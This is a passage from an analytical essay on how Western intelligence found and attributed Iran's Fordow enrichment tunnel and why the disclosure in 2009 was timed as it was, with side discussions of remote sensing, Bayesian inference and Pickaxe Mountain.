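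The most useful public survey of the methods comes from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the U.S. government. Happer, Cornwall and colleagues (1999), in *Characterization of Underground Facilities*, asked how one could learn the layout and purpose of a tunnel from outside. They concluded that satellites and aircraft can help to find a site but do not readily show what it does, and that most other instruments have to be close to it. Some of their assessments were:

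| Method | What it can show | Working distance | Outlook in 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing pictures over time | Entrances, shape | Satellite or aircraft | Promising |
| Spectroscopy (analyzing light from the site) | Substances the plant releases | Satellite or aircraft | Promising |
| Vibration sensing | Presence and location of machines | Up to 1 km for ground sensors; aircraft or satellite for lasers | Promising |
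| Power-line monitoring | Current, voltage, type of machinery | About 100 m | Promising |
| Magnetic fields from machinery | Location of machines | About 1 km | Uncertain |
| Gravity gradients | Size, shape | About 100 m | Uncertain |

Thermal cameras work well on diffusion plants. Bernstein examined satellite images of the plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, where each of the three process buildings covered 11 to 13 hectares. The roofs were typically 10 to 15 degrees warmer than the air around them. A centrifuge plant with the same output would have about a tenth of the roof area and give off about a tenth of the heat. It would fill at most one 120 m pixel of his images, and he wanted about ten pixels to be confident that a plant was running. The thermal pixels of Landsat 8, launched in 2013, are still 100 m wide (Pabian 2015, *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification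 Technology*).

Fordow is even harder to detect by its heat, because its centrifuges are under a mountain rather than a roof. The noon sun delivers about a kilowatt to each square meter of ground, so 1.2 MW is about as much heat as it delivers to a sixth of a soccer field. The chillers also release this heat into moving air, which carries it away. A sharper thermal camera might pick out the chillers, especially at night, but that would only show that something inside needed cooling.

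Warm exhaust can also give away a vent by making the view behind it shimmer. Happer and colleagues calculated that an observer on the ground 3 km away could easily see this through a 6 cm lens if the background was several kilometers behind the vent. From above, the background is the ground just below the warm air. If the air was 3 m above the ground and bent light by the angle in their example, the image would shift by 3 mm, far too little for a satellite to detect.

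In one test, a laser detected vibration at the surface 50 m above a tunnel-boring machine. Happer and colleagues expected much weaker signals from the fans and elevators of a finished facility. Lasers would work better when pointed at a vent, a transformer or an exposed water pipe, but a well-hidden site may have none in view.

Sensors in the ground are more sensitive, but rock absorbs high-pitched vibrations quickly. The study gives a range of 200 to 600 m through rock at 250 vibrations a second. An IR-1 rotor turns about 1,000 times a second, which by the same reasoning reduces the range to 50 to 150 m. Fordow's halls are so deep that someone would have to plant the sensors almost directly above them, inside a Revolutionary Guard base. Pumps and fans run more slowly and would be detectable from farther away, but nearly every occupied tunnel has them.

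**Magnetic fields.** Electric motors leak weak magnetic fields, which fall off with the cube of the distance and have to be detected against natural noise from lightning. Habib estimated that instruments could detect 1,000 P-2 centrifuges from 1 to 2 km away if nothing shielded the motors. He estimated that a 10 mm aluminum casing would cut the range to 150 m at best, and a 50 mm casing to less than 10 m. Tripling the number of centrifuges would add only about 20 percent to the range, because the field weakens so quickly with distance and the fields of separate motors partly cancel. At the frequency Habib assumed, 85 m of wet soil would weaken the field to about a tenth of its strength, but dry rock would weaken it much less.

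**Power lines.** The electricity supply is the utility most likely to reveal a tunnel's purpose. Happer and colleagues describe airborne magnetic sensors that can trace power lines, including those buried up to 100 m deep. A small device placed on or beside a line could then record when the site is busy, and distortions in the current could indicate the type of equipment. This might work for centrifuges because their motors run at a much higher frequency than the grid's. Habib also suggests checking the lines for electrical noise from the plant. But many ordinary factories also use frequency converters, and an agent or a drone would have to deliver the device. Fordow also had no centrifuge current to measure in 2009.

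A large cavity slightly changes the pull of gravity above it. By the study's formula, an instrument could detect a tunnel from up to 29 times the tunnel's radius above its center. Fordow's main hall has roughly the cross-section of a round tunnel 5.75 m in radius, so the maximum distance would be 167 m. An aircraft would have to pass within about 80 m of the mountainside to detect the hall, and the measurement would not show what was inside.

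**Uranium traces.** Some uranium compounds glow faintly in sunlight, and Happer and colleagues thought a satellite with the right filters might detect this glow on contaminated ground. Centrifuge plants are poor targets for this method because the gas in their pipes is below atmospheric pressure, so a leak draws air in instead of letting uranium out. Iran also told the IAEA in October 2009 that it had not yet brought nuclear material to Fordow.

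Even searchers who control the ground can miss tunnels. South Korean and American troops spent 16 years looking for North Korean tunnels under the demilitarized zone, using drilling rigs, seismic sensors and aerial photographs. By 1990 they had found four, though defectors indicated that North Korea had completed about a dozen by the 1970s. The North Koreans had used artillery practice to mask the sound of their blasting. Happer and colleagues attribute the four finds mainly to defectors, North Korean mistakes and luck.

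Analysts can also find a site and misidentify its purpose. In 1998 the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency concluded from satellite images that North Korea was building an underground reactor at Kumchang-ri. American inspectors later visited and found that the site was not nuclear (Lewis 2005). Pabian lists a suspected centrifuge plant in Syria that turned out to be a cotton mill.

### The shafts as targets in 2025

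The shafts became more important when the United States began planning to bomb the plant. Unredacted (2012), the National Security Archive's blog, wrote that nobody knew for sure whether bombing could destroy Fordow. The halls were probably too deep for a single bomb to reach through solid rock, but a bomb that entered through a shaft would have less rock to penetrate.

According to Caine, the planners chose the two ventilation shafts as entry points and assigned six bombs to each. Iran had tried to block the shafts with concrete in the days before the attack. The first bomb at each shaft was meant to break the concrete cap, and the next four were meant to fall through the opening at more than 300 m per second and explode inside. The sixth was a spare in case an earlier bomb or aircraft failed. The planners expected blast and pressure spreading through the open tunnels to cause most of the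 damage. Caine said that all the bombs went where intended, but he left it to the intelligence agencies to assess the damage.

Destroying the utilities might have stopped the plant even if the halls had survived. Albright told CNN shortly before the American strike that Israel could probably wreck the tunnel entrances and the ventilation system. He thought Iran would need months to restart the plant if Israel also cut off the electricity.

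The United States thus used the position of the shafts 17 years after the date Caine gave for the picture. Iran had camouflaged at least one shaft in the meantime, but it could not move the openings without digging new shafts. Besides the old picture, the planners needed to know about the concrete caps that Iran had just added, and Caine said they knew the caps' dimensions.

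## How analysts learned what the tunnel was for

Satellites are not known to have shown anything at Fordow before 2009 that only an enrichment plant would need. An army enlarging a missile store would also have needed portals, cement, air shafts and a power line. Establishing what the site was for, known as attribution, therefore took longer than finding it. The CIA noticed the mountain in 2006, but U.S. officials said they became highly confident of the site's purpose only in 2009. By then they had evidence from inside Iran.

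### Why the visible clues were not enough

Brannan's remark that Iran's military had hundreds of similar tunnels describes a base-rate problem. If nearly all tunnels have ordinary military uses, a clue that fits an enrichment plant well will still usually turn up at something else. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the effect. It is simplest to use with odds:

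odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the number of times more likely the evidence is at an enrichment plant than at an ordinary tunnel.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that Iran has 200 military tunnels and that exactly one of them hides an enrichment plant. Before anyone looks at a picture, the odds that a particular tunnel is the plant are 1 to 199. Suppose also that air defenses are 5 times as likely at an enrichment plant as at another tunnel, and renewed digging 4 times as likely. For a tunnel with both:

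1/199 × 5 × 4 = 20/199, or a probability of 20/219 = 9 percent

About 40 of the 199 ordinary tunnels have air defenses, and about 10 of those also have new digging. If the plant is certain to have both signs, it is one of about 11 tunnels that look alike from above.

Now suppose that a credible person with inside access says that this tunnel is an enrichment plant, and that such a report is 100 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false:

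20/199 × 100 = 2,000/199, or a probability of 2,000/2,199 = 91 percent

The pictures still contribute a good deal to that result. For a tunnel with no air defenses or digging, the odds would start at 1 to 199, and the same report would raise the probability to only 33 percent.

We can multiply the ratios like this only if the clues are independent, which means that among ordinary tunnels, those with air defenses are no more likely than the rest to have new digging. That is doubtful. An army that decides to expand an important missile base may dig there and defend it for the same reason. If renewed digging is only 1.5 times as likely at a plant once we know about the air defenses, the pictures give 4 percent instead of 9. The other inputs matter too:

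| Change to the example | After the pictures | After the inside report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 91% |
| Digging counts for 1.5 instead of 4 | 4% | 79% |
| Only a 50% chance that a hidden plant exists at all | 5% | 83% |
| The report counts for 10 instead of 100 | 9% | 50% |

Western agencies disagreed about whether Iran had a hidden plant. Analysts who had watched the exposure of Natanz assumed that Iran would build another secret site. But in the text of the November 2007 U.S. National Intelligence Estimate issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the American agencies jointly judged that Iran's covert enrichment efforts had probably stopped in 2003 and had probably not restarted "through at least mid-2007". They also thought, with moderate confidence, that Iran would probably use covert sites if it ever made uranium for a weapon. An analyst who accepted the estimate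 had less reason to suspect any given tunnel.

Air defenses and digging could not rule out the theory that Fordow was a decoy, because a good decoy would need both. More satellite pictures of the same kind would not have helped much. Analysts needed evidence that Iran would not have expected them to see.

### The British source

By one account, analysts learned the tunnel's purpose from British intelligence in April 2008. *Executed British mole was key to eliminating any doubts* (2023), a New York Times investigation reprinted in the Irish Times, describes a senior British intelligence official who flew to Tel Aviv that month and told the Israelis that Britain had a human source with high-level access to Iran's nuclear and defense secrets. Three Western officials said that Britain shared the source's information about Fordow with Israel and other friendly agencies that year. Those agencies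 had long known from satellite pictures that Iran was building inside the mountain, but they had thought the site was for military storage. Yoni Koren, then chief of staff to Israel's defense minister, said that the information "shocked us".

The newspaper named the source as Alireza Akbari, a former commander in the Revolutionary Guard. He was deputy defense minister from 2000 to 2004, according to the United States Institute of Peace. Officials told the New York Times that he began giving Britain nuclear secrets in 2004. Part of his job that year was to persuade foreign embassies in Tehran that Iran was not seeking a bomb, so he had an official reason to meet the British ambassador regularly.

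Iran arrested Akbari later in 2008 on suspicion of spying for Britain and held him for four months. He did not confess, powerful friends vouched for him, and the authorities let him go. He later settled in London and became a British citizen. He went back to Iran in 2019, and the authorities arrested him again and hanged him in January 2023.

Akbari's family denies that he was a spy. After the execution, Iranian state television showed videos in which he described how British intelligence had recruited him. But in a recording that his family obtained and BBC Persian broadcast, he said his confessions had been coerced. According to USIP, he said interrogators tortured him for 3,500 hours over ten months. The Irish Times reports that the family says the government fabricated many of the statements in the videos, although many of the dates and events were correct. Britain has never acknowledged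 him as an agent. A Foreign Office spokesperson declined to comment, citing a long-standing policy on intelligence matters, and the U.S. State Department and National Security Council also said they could not comment.

The confession should count for almost nothing, given how Iran obtained it. The evidence that Britain had some source on Fordow is better, because that claim was published long before the execution. In late 2009, Ben-Yishai wrote in *British agent exposed true purpose of Qom reactor* that American, British and Israeli satellites had recorded the construction for years, but that the West learned its purpose only from an agent of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. In 2019, The New York Times also attributed the information to a British spy. The evidence that this spy was Akbari is weaker, because it comes from unnamed officials, some of them Iranians with links to the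 Revolutionary Guard, and Iran had a motive to justify executing him.

Ben-Yishai wrote that Iran had exposed the agent, and The Jewish Chronicle's *How Iran's secret A-plant was exposed* reported that Iran had captured an MI6 spy several months earlier and learned from this that the West knew about the plant. These early reports do not fit Akbari well, because he was free in the summer of 2009 and kept the trust of senior Iranians for another decade. They may be a garbled version of his arrest in 2008, or they may be about somebody else, in which case Britain had two sources or the New York Times named the wrong man.

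The published accounts also don't explain how Akbari would have known about Fordow or what he reported about the tunnel. According to USIP, he left the government in 2004, at least two years before visible work at the site resumed. His brother told the New York Times that he retired from official posts only in 2008 and kept advising senior officials, which would have given him more opportunity to learn about it.

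Even a well-placed source can mislead an agency. Iranian officials said that after arresting Akbari in 2019, they regularly made him log in to a British-supplied computer to deceive his handlers. If Iran had caught him and used him this way in 2008, his report on Fordow might have been part of the decoy that some analysts suspected. The agencies needed confirmation from people or equipment that Iran did not control.

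### The missing physicist

In the autumn of 2009, public speculation centered on another Iranian, Shahram Amiri. He was a nuclear physics researcher at a university linked to Iran's military, and he had disappeared in May on a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia. Sahimi (2009), in *The case of the missing Iranian nuclear physicist*, reported that Amiri had worked at the Qom site. Sahimi also noted that American officials repeatedly dated their increased confidence to "earlier this year", around the time Amiri disappeared. Ynet's *Intelligence sources* relayed a Sunday Telegraph report, based on French sources, that Amiri had defected to the United States.

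Amiri is unlikely to have been the first to reveal the plant's purpose. If the New York Times is right about the April 2008 report, it came more than a year before he vanished. Leon Panetta, who became CIA director in 2009, had heard about the site that January. TIME wrote that there was little doubt about its purpose by the spring, so if Amiri contributed at all, it would have been at the very end. The American talking points also described the plant as "unknown to all but the most senior" officials of the civilian nuclear agency. Amiri, a university researcher, could have been an exception, but Sahimi gives no evidence that he was at Fordow.

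### Intercepts, computers and covert operations

The fullest account of the other evidence appeared in the Washington Post on 24 October 2009, the day before inspectors were due at the site. The International Reporting Project's *Iranian site prompts U.S. to rethink assessment* reproduces the article. Intelligence officials from several countries, speaking anonymously, told the newspaper that the CIA had worked with allied services on sophisticated eavesdropping operations. Intercepted communications revealed that Iran planned to install only 3,000 centrifuges. By 2008, the officials said, a series of breakthroughs had confirmed that the site was an enrichment plant and shown how much electricity it would use.

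The agencies must have obtained the electricity figure, directly or indirectly, from Iranian plans or from people who knew them, because Fordow had no centrifuges in 2008 and so there was no current for a sensor to measure. A plan is much stronger evidence than a power line, because a missile store can also have a power line but its plans would have no reason to include 3,000 centrifuges.

The Americans may also have read such plans on Iranian computers. Jacquard, the French consultant who described the debate over a decoy, told TIME that doubts faded as agencies shared what they had, and that the Americans could add "what was being learned through the infiltration of Iranian computers". He is the only named source for the infiltration, and he did not say whose computers they were or what was on them. Panetta confirmed only that the CIA had spent months in 2009 trying to get better intelligence,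 partly by "conducting covert operations into that area". He refused to describe the operations or explain how the agency concluded that the plant was nuclear.

Early in 2009, according to the U.S. government's talking points, Iran was installing the infrastructure that centrifuges require. This is probably the most specific clue that the government made public. Centrifuge mounting pads, cascade pipes and cold traps would be useless in an ammunition store. All of this was under the mountain, so the agencies must have learned of it from someone who had seen it, from intercepted communications, or by tracing the purchase or manufacture of parts. A White House official hinted at the last of these in September 2009, when he said that the three governments had prepared a briefing on the plant and on the places that were making materials and equipment for it.

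The agencies acknowledged in the talking points that they still did not know what type of centrifuge Iran would install. The Washington Post's sources did not know where the plant would get its uranium, and one of them inferred that there was "almost certainly" another secret facility. Direct evidence established that Fordow was an enrichment plant, but the agencies had no document that assigned it to a weapons program. They inferred that Iran meant to make bomb material there from the plant's size, which was too small for reactor fuel, and from the lack of any other convincing use. They had considered whether it was a pilot plant for new centrifuges, but rejected the idea because Iran already had two such facilities and ran both far below capacity.

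The number of independent sources is unclear. Sahimi quotes a U.S. official who said that the government had "multiple, independent sources", and Ben-Yishai wrote that information from another Western agency matched the British agent's. In the invented example, a second independent report that multiplied the odds by 10 would raise the probability from 91 to 99 percent, but a report from an agency that had heard about Fordow from the British would add nothing. Analysts risked counting the same information twice after April 2008, because the British information soon reached several Western services. The intercepts and the signs of installation are better candidates for independent confirmation, provided that the agencies did not interpret vague evidence in light of what the agent had already told them.

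Some people doubted the evidence in 2009. Gareth Porter, in Global Issues' *U.S. Story on Iran Nuke Facility Doesn't Add Up* (2009), quoted a former U.S. official who had seen a summary of the intelligence and thought that the agencies "didn't have the goods". The inspection a month later showed that the conclusion was correct. The evidence could still have been weak, but the details make that less likely. Before any inspector had entered the tunnels, the U.S. government had said roughly how many centrifuges the plant would hold, that they would be in the tunnels, and that the supporting equipment was going in. The number alone could have been luck, since Forden got close to it by measuring the wrong building, but it is much less likely that all three details were.

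### Who knew what, and when

Public accounts differ on when the agencies understood what the tunnel was for. At the White House briefing on 25 September 2009, an official said that "from the very beginning" the United States had information that Fordow was meant to be a covert centrifuge plant. According to other accounts, the agencies learned this much later.

| Account | Early view of the site | When the purpose became clear |
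|---|---|---|
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence, November 2007 | Covert enrichment had probably not restarted by mid-2007 | Does not mention the site |
| White House, September 2009 | Information pointed to a centrifuge plant from the beginning | Very strong case "within the last few months" |
| Deccan Herald, 2009 | One of several suspect sites | Summer 2009 |
| TIME, October 2009 | Analysts considered several explanations | Little doubt by spring 2009 |
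| International Reporting Project, October 2009 | Under study since at least 2004 | Confirmed by 2008 |
| Ben-Yishai, late 2009 | Satellites showed construction but not its purpose | When an MI6 agent reported it |
| The Irish Times, 2023 | Military storage | April 2008 |

Several of these dates can be right at once. The agencies could have received the British report in April 2008, confirmed it from intercepts later that year, and waited until 2009 for enough evidence to accuse Iran in public. An unnamed counterterrorism official told TIME that in early 2009 the agencies knew enough to reach a "high-confidence conclusion". In American intelligence reports, high confidence refers mainly to the quality of the evidence behind a judgment, so an analyst could have thought in 2008 that Fordow was very probably an enrichment plant without having high confidence in that judgment.

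The standard of proof was also unusually high. A government that was 91 percent confident would be wrong about one time in eleven, and the United States had gone to war in 2003 over Iraqi weapons that did not exist. When reporters at the briefing asked repeatedly about faulty intelligence, an official replied that the three services had worked together to build "an airtight case".

Different agencies may also have known different things. Koren said the British had people in places where neither Israel nor the United States had any. A British officer could have had a report about centrifuges while an American or Israeli analyst thought the site was for storage. The White House official was presenting a joint case, and by "we" he may have meant all three governments. But no public account says Britain had information about centrifuges at Fordow before 2008.

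Alternatively, the official may have meant the beginning of the enrichment project, not of the tunnel. Four days after the announcement, Brannan (2009) argued in *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-purposed* that the tunnel visible in 2004 and 2005 was originally military, and that the civilian nuclear agency probably took it over after March 2005. If so, analysts who took the early site for a military facility were being reasonable, and others could have learned of the new purpose when the project changed hands. The documents seized in 2018 show that the tunnel had a nuclear role even earlier. But as far as the Institute for Science and International Security could determine in its *Summary of Report*, Western intelligence did not know about that role until the seizure, so the official cannot have meant the tunnel's actual beginning.

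The 2007 estimate is the hardest evidence to reconcile with early knowledge of the tunnel's purpose. If American agencies had known, when work resumed in 2006 or early 2007, that Iran was building a secret centrifuge plant, they would hardly have written in November 2007 that covert enrichment efforts had probably not restarted by the middle of that year. Porter made this point in IPS's *NIE Reveals Qom Facility Followed 2007 Bush Threats* (2009). An intelligence source who knew the full classified text told him that it cited no evidence of a second enrichment site, although Fordow was under surveillance at the time. The U.S. government held in September 2009 that the Fordow information did not in itself contradict the estimate. That is defensible if "enrichment efforts" means work on enriching uranium and excludes building a hall to do it in later, but it does not explain why the agencies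 would have left such a hall out of the estimate.

The estimate does not support Porter's conclusion that Iran had not begun the plant by mid-2007. It is evidence of what American agencies knew, and they could easily have had pictures of the construction without recognizing what it was for. Building materials were piled beside the portals that June.

The White House official's phrase was probably hindsight or exaggeration. Once the agencies learned the tunnel's purpose in 2008, they could recognize the start of an enrichment plant in the 2007 pictures. The official also had a reason to stress early knowledge, because he was arguing that Iran already meant to keep the plant secret when construction began. The people who credited a British agent had their own reasons too, but their version fits better with the 2007 estimate and with Albright and colleagues' report that one allied government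 began to take a nuclear use more seriously in late 2007. Most likely, the agencies watched a suspicious tunnel for about two years, learned what it was for in 2008, and spent another year making sure.

### Tunnels whose purpose is still unknown

Analysts now have many more pictures than they had in 2009, but working out what a tunnel is for is not much easier. In November 2026, the Institute for Science and International Security drew attention to a new tunnel complex near Behjatabad in central Iran. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) reports that visible construction began in December 2025, a road appeared the next month, and tunnels on the eastern and western sides followed by the summer. A picture from 24 November 2026 showed at least four active tunnel entrances, several checkpoints, a perimeter wall and what looked like an explosives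 store.

The institute said construction was unusually fast and it could not rule out a nuclear purpose. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US research group, thought the site could be a missile base because its location and entrances resembled those of other Iranian facilities, but said it was too early to tell. Judging by the base rate, a missile base is more likely. The site is 62 km from both the Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain nuclear sites, too far to make a nuclear use much more likely.

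Pickaxe Mountain has a much stronger connection with the nuclear program. It is only 2 km from Natanz, and Iran announced in 2020 that it would build a centrifuge assembly hall there after an explosion wrecked an earlier workshop. Analysts therefore have to establish which kind of nuclear work Iran intends to do inside, without first having to pick the site out of hundreds of military tunnels. CSIS lists three likely answers: the assembly hall that Iran announced, an enrichment plant that could bring Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium to weapons grade, or research and processing related to nuclear weapons, such as making uranium metal.

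Six years of pictures have not settled the question, because the tunnels, hardened portals and security fence would suit any of the three. Albright thought Iran had probably moved centrifuges into the tunnels, as Israeli intelligence claimed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says*. But even if that is true, it does little to distinguish an enrichment plant from an assembly hall, because both would contain centrifuges. It would help more to know whether Iran has installed cascade piping and equipment for handling uranium gas.

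CSIS doubts that Iran is enriching uranium there yet. Construction was still under way in the summer of 2026, security inside the site had not visibly increased, and the pictures showed only construction vehicles. These are reasonable signs that a plant is not operating, but they do not show what it will do when finished.

Inspectors could answer the question quickly, but the IAEA has never had access to the site, DW reports. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said in September 2026 that satellite pictures showed movement around the complex but that inspectors did not know what was happening inside, according to Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026). Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, had also pointed out the limits of satellite pictures a year earlier and called for inspectors to check the site on the ground, but his government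 has not let them in. Iran says there is currently no nuclear activity there, Cook reports.

Defense One's *How AI Is Revealing the Secrets of Iran’s Nascent Centrifuge Factory* (2021) describes how researchers associated with CISAC, an international security center at Stanford University, tried to track the workforce at a new tunnel complex just south of Natanz. The complex matches Pickaxe Mountain in location, starting date and announced purpose. Workers who spend the day underground are hard to count in satellite pictures, so the researchers used software from the company Orbital Insight to count vehicles instead. They used 84 pictures, taken between May 2018 and May 2021, of a parking lot outside the main Natanz site and a support area for the new construction.

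The pictures were on average 13 days apart, so the researchers could date the start of construction to between 30 August and 14 September 2020. The number of vehicles rose ninefold over the next three months, then fell in the spring of 2021. The researchers also saw that Iran had hardened the roads and built a new parking lot. They concluded that the facility was mostly complete. Allison Puccioni, one of the researchers, expected Iran to finish fitting it out, and possibly to start assembling centrifuges, in 18 months to two years.

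That would have been around the first half of 2023. CSIS's radar series shows heavy construction until April 2024 and another surge from January 2026, so the forecast was wrong by at least three years. The researchers had probably read too much into the fall in vehicles. Fewer vehicles may mean that the work is done, but the crew may also be waiting for materials, arriving by bus or parking somewhere else. The vehicle counts also could not show whether the crew was building an assembly hall or an enrichment plant. The researchers called the site a centrifuge assembly hall, but they took that purpose from Iran's announcement.

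## Why the three governments waited to reveal the plant

The American, British and French governments watched Fordow for about three years before they told the inspectors or the public. At the White House briefing on 25 September 2009, a reporter asked why the governments had not alerted the world earlier, when Iran had built less of the plant. An official replied that early disclosure would have been "a terrible mistake", because at that stage such a site "could have multiple uses". He later added that the governments had wanted to wait until construction "caught up with that intent".

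### The case for waiting

An early accusation would have been hard to prove. In 2007, inspectors would have found excavated halls and cement, and Iran could have told them it was building an ammunition store. Iran might not have let them in at all. Early in 2006 it had cut inspectors' access from dozens of sites to Natanz alone, according to a New York Times article in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2009), a collection of press reports. Once accused, Iran could have finished the tunnels as a military store and put its centrifuges somewhere the agencies were not watching.

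A false accusation would also have been damaging so soon after the Iraq war. Obama told reporters that he had held the information back for months to "make sure the intelligence is right". In the invented example of 200 tunnels, a government that relied only on air defenses and digging would have been wrong in about ten out of eleven accusations.

By waiting, the governments risked letting Iran finish the plant. On 25 September officials thought Iran was at least a few months from installing all the centrifuges. Even then, with machines that performed like those at Natanz, it would have needed about eleven months to turn 3.5 percent uranium into enough material for one bomb. But the Americans did not know which centrifuge Iran would install. Crail's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* puts the newer P-2 design at about two and a half times the speed of the old one, which would cut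 the eleven months to a little over four. The governments would also have had to notice when the plant started, and they could have lost their information about the inside at any time if Iran had caught a source.

The agencies most likely learned the tunnel's purpose in 2008, in which case they had no accusation to hold back for the first two years. The phrase "caught up with that intent" suggests instead that they knew the purpose all along and lacked only the proof. Weak evidence explains the delay until the spring of 2009, when, according to the officials, the agencies detected equipment going into the tunnels. From then until September, the governments waited mostly for diplomatic reasons.

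### From the transition to Pittsburgh

Obama learned of the site in late 2008, as president-elect. He wanted to negotiate with Iran, and in April 2009 he told aides that if talks began, the facts about this site should be presented early. One official told the New York Times that negotiations would mean little if they dealt only with the sites Iran had admitted to.

In late July, after the protests over Iran's disputed election had died down, Obama asked for a joint presentation by the American, British and French intelligence services. According to the New York Times account reprinted by the USAF Counterproliferation Center, he might use it if Iran refused to negotiate, if somebody leaked the information, or if Iran declared the plant itself. The U.S. government's question-and-answer sheet gives the deadline as the third week of September, around the opening of the United Nations General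 Assembly. TIME reported that Obama planned to reveal the plant in his speech there if Iran stayed away from the talks.

TIME reported that the Europeans wanted to expose the plant at once, while the Americans were more cautious. Roland Jacquard, the French consultant, thought the growing file had made the Americans more patient and the Europeans more anxious. Then, in early September, Iran agreed to talks in Geneva on 1 October, which removed the planned reason for using the speech. On the weekend of 19 and 20 September, American officials still had not decided when to go public.

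Iran's letter to the IAEA, dated Monday 21 September, forced the decision. IAEA officials told two of Obama's advisers about it in New York on Tuesday evening, and five advisers argued over the response in a hotel room until the early hours. On Wednesday afternoon Obama told the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, about the plant. He had not mentioned it at his earlier meeting with China's president, Hu Jintao, so a White House adviser told the Chinese.

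European officials urged Obama to make the accusation on Thursday morning, when he was due to chair the UN Security Council. White House officials objected that they would not have time to brief their allies and the IAEA first. Obama also did not want to draw attention away from a nuclear nonproliferation resolution he was sponsoring, which the council adopted unanimously. The French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, was visibly impatient. He contrasted the dream of a nuclear-free future with two immediate nuclear crises, according to Benhorin's *Sarkozy calls for immediate action on Iran*.

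During the session, Obama's national security adviser, James Jones, led his Russian counterpart out of the chamber and told him that the United States was about to reveal the plant. The three intelligence services briefed the IAEA in Vienna that afternoon, and officials in Washington briefed congressional leaders. On Friday morning Obama, Sarkozy and the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, made the announcement in Pittsburgh, where they were attending a summit. American officials were still briefing the Russians, Chinese and Germans on the technical details that day.

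The official documents give different days for the inspectors' briefing. The American talking points, *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, put it on Wednesday. The State Department's *Existence of a Covert Uranium Enrichment Facility in Iran* (2009), a cable to all American embassies and consulates, puts it on Thursday 24 September, and the White House official specified Thursday afternoon, Vienna time. Obama (2009), in *Remarks With President Nicolas Sarkozy of France and Prime Minister Gordon Brown*, said on Friday that the briefing had taken place "yesterday in Vienna".

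The briefing almost certainly took place on Thursday. Obama's advisers heard about the letter only on Tuesday evening, about midnight in Vienna, and then spent the night debating what to do. The talking points may reflect an earlier plan. An IAEA (2009) news item contains a similar slip, dating Iran's declaration to 24 September, although the agency's formal reports give 21 September. Iran's letter came before the briefing, whichever date for the briefing is correct.

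### Why Iran wrote its letter

Iran wrote in the letter that it had "decided to construct" a pilot plant for enrichment up to 5 percent, that the necessary infrastructure was in place, and that it would send more information "in an appropriate and due time". The description was so vague that the State Department could only assume Iran meant Fordow.

American officials gave three versions of why Iran wrote it:

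| Source | Explanation |
|---|---|
| White House briefing | Iran had learned that the site was no longer secret |
| *Public Points for Qom Disclosure* | Iran may have feared that the site would soon become known |
| U.S. government question-and-answer sheet | "We do not know" |

The last answer comes from a part of the sheet that the intelligence agencies drafted themselves. Even at the White House briefing, the official's confidence varied. He first said "we also learned that the Iranians learned" that the secret was out, then changed this to "we believe", though he also told a reporter that the Americans had known it before the letter arrived.

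These statements are compatible, because the agencies could have had good evidence that Iran had discovered the surveillance without knowing whether that was why it wrote to the IAEA. The White House official said that he could not speculate about Iran's motives. But in his opening statement he had mentioned Iran's possible wish to disclose the plant right after its discovery of the surveillance, and most of the press reported that the discovery led to the disclosure.

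A bigger problem is that the officials gave conflicting dates for when they learned of Iran's discovery. They told the New York Times it was late spring and the Washington Post it was around early September. If the earlier date is right, Iran waited three or four months after finding out before it wrote, so something else must explain the letter's timing. The later date fits the letter better, but Iran agreed to the Geneva talks at about the same time, which could also have prompted the letter. None of the officials would explain how Iran had found out.

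The approaching talks probably determined when Iran sent its letter, whatever it knew. If Iran suspected that the plant had been discovered, it would not have wanted the other side to raise it first at the talks in Geneva. By writing first, it could claim to have declared the plant voluntarily, as President Ahmadinejad did that week. Iran sent the overdue design of the Darkhovin reactor the day after the letter, which suggests that it was clearing up its record before the talks, although it may have done this partly to make the Fordow letter look routine.

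Arms Control Wonk's *Modified Limited Hangout @ Qom, MNSR* (2009) takes its title from the Watergate tapes, in which Nixon's aides discussed admitting part of a story to protect the rest. Iran's letter similarly declared the plant without saying where it was. That put a declaration on record in case the West already knew about Fordow, without telling the West where to look if it didn't.

### Gareth Porter's objections

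Within days of the announcement, Gareth Porter argued in the Global Issues article that the official story was inconsistent. He pointed out that the Americans said they had prepared a briefing for the IAEA over the summer but had given it only after Iran's letter. He also noted the change from "learned" to "believe". When a reporter asked whether the United States would have kept the secret through the October talks if Iran had not found out, the official replied that it was "impossible to turn back the clock". Porter took this to mean that there had been no plan to tell anyone, presumably because the evidence was still ambiguous.

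He was right that the officials had presented an inference as something firmer, but he was probably wrong about the plan. The three services briefed the IAEA less than two days after the White House heard about the letter, and their presentation was detailed enough to cover the plant's design. They could hardly have agreed on all that from scratch in that time. But the Americans had no date for disclosure. Officials did promise disclosure "early in any dialogue process" in the question-and-answer sheet, but they wrote that after the event, when they had reason to make their silence look temporary.

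Porter argued more broadly that Iran had never meant to hide Fordow from the IAEA. He thought it had been waiting for a politically useful moment to declare the plant, and wanted to do so before satellite pictures revealed its purpose. In his view, Iran left out the details to find out how much the Americans knew. He linked the timing to the coming talks and to Iran's 14 September announcement about smaller backup plants.

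The reporting rule is not enough to determine whether he was right. Under the older version, which Iran said it was following, the letter was at least nine months early, but Iran could have sent it early either by choice or because it was forced to. A better test would have been whether Iran reported the plant in 2010 if nobody had found it, but the events of September 2009 made that impossible.

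Porter's theory also does not make Iran's silence legal. On the day of the announcement, Acton (2009) argued in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* that Iran had broken the stricter rule it accepted in 2003. Five days later, the IAEA's director general agreed that Iran had violated its obligations. The IAEA cited Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement to argue that Iran could not drop the rule on its own.

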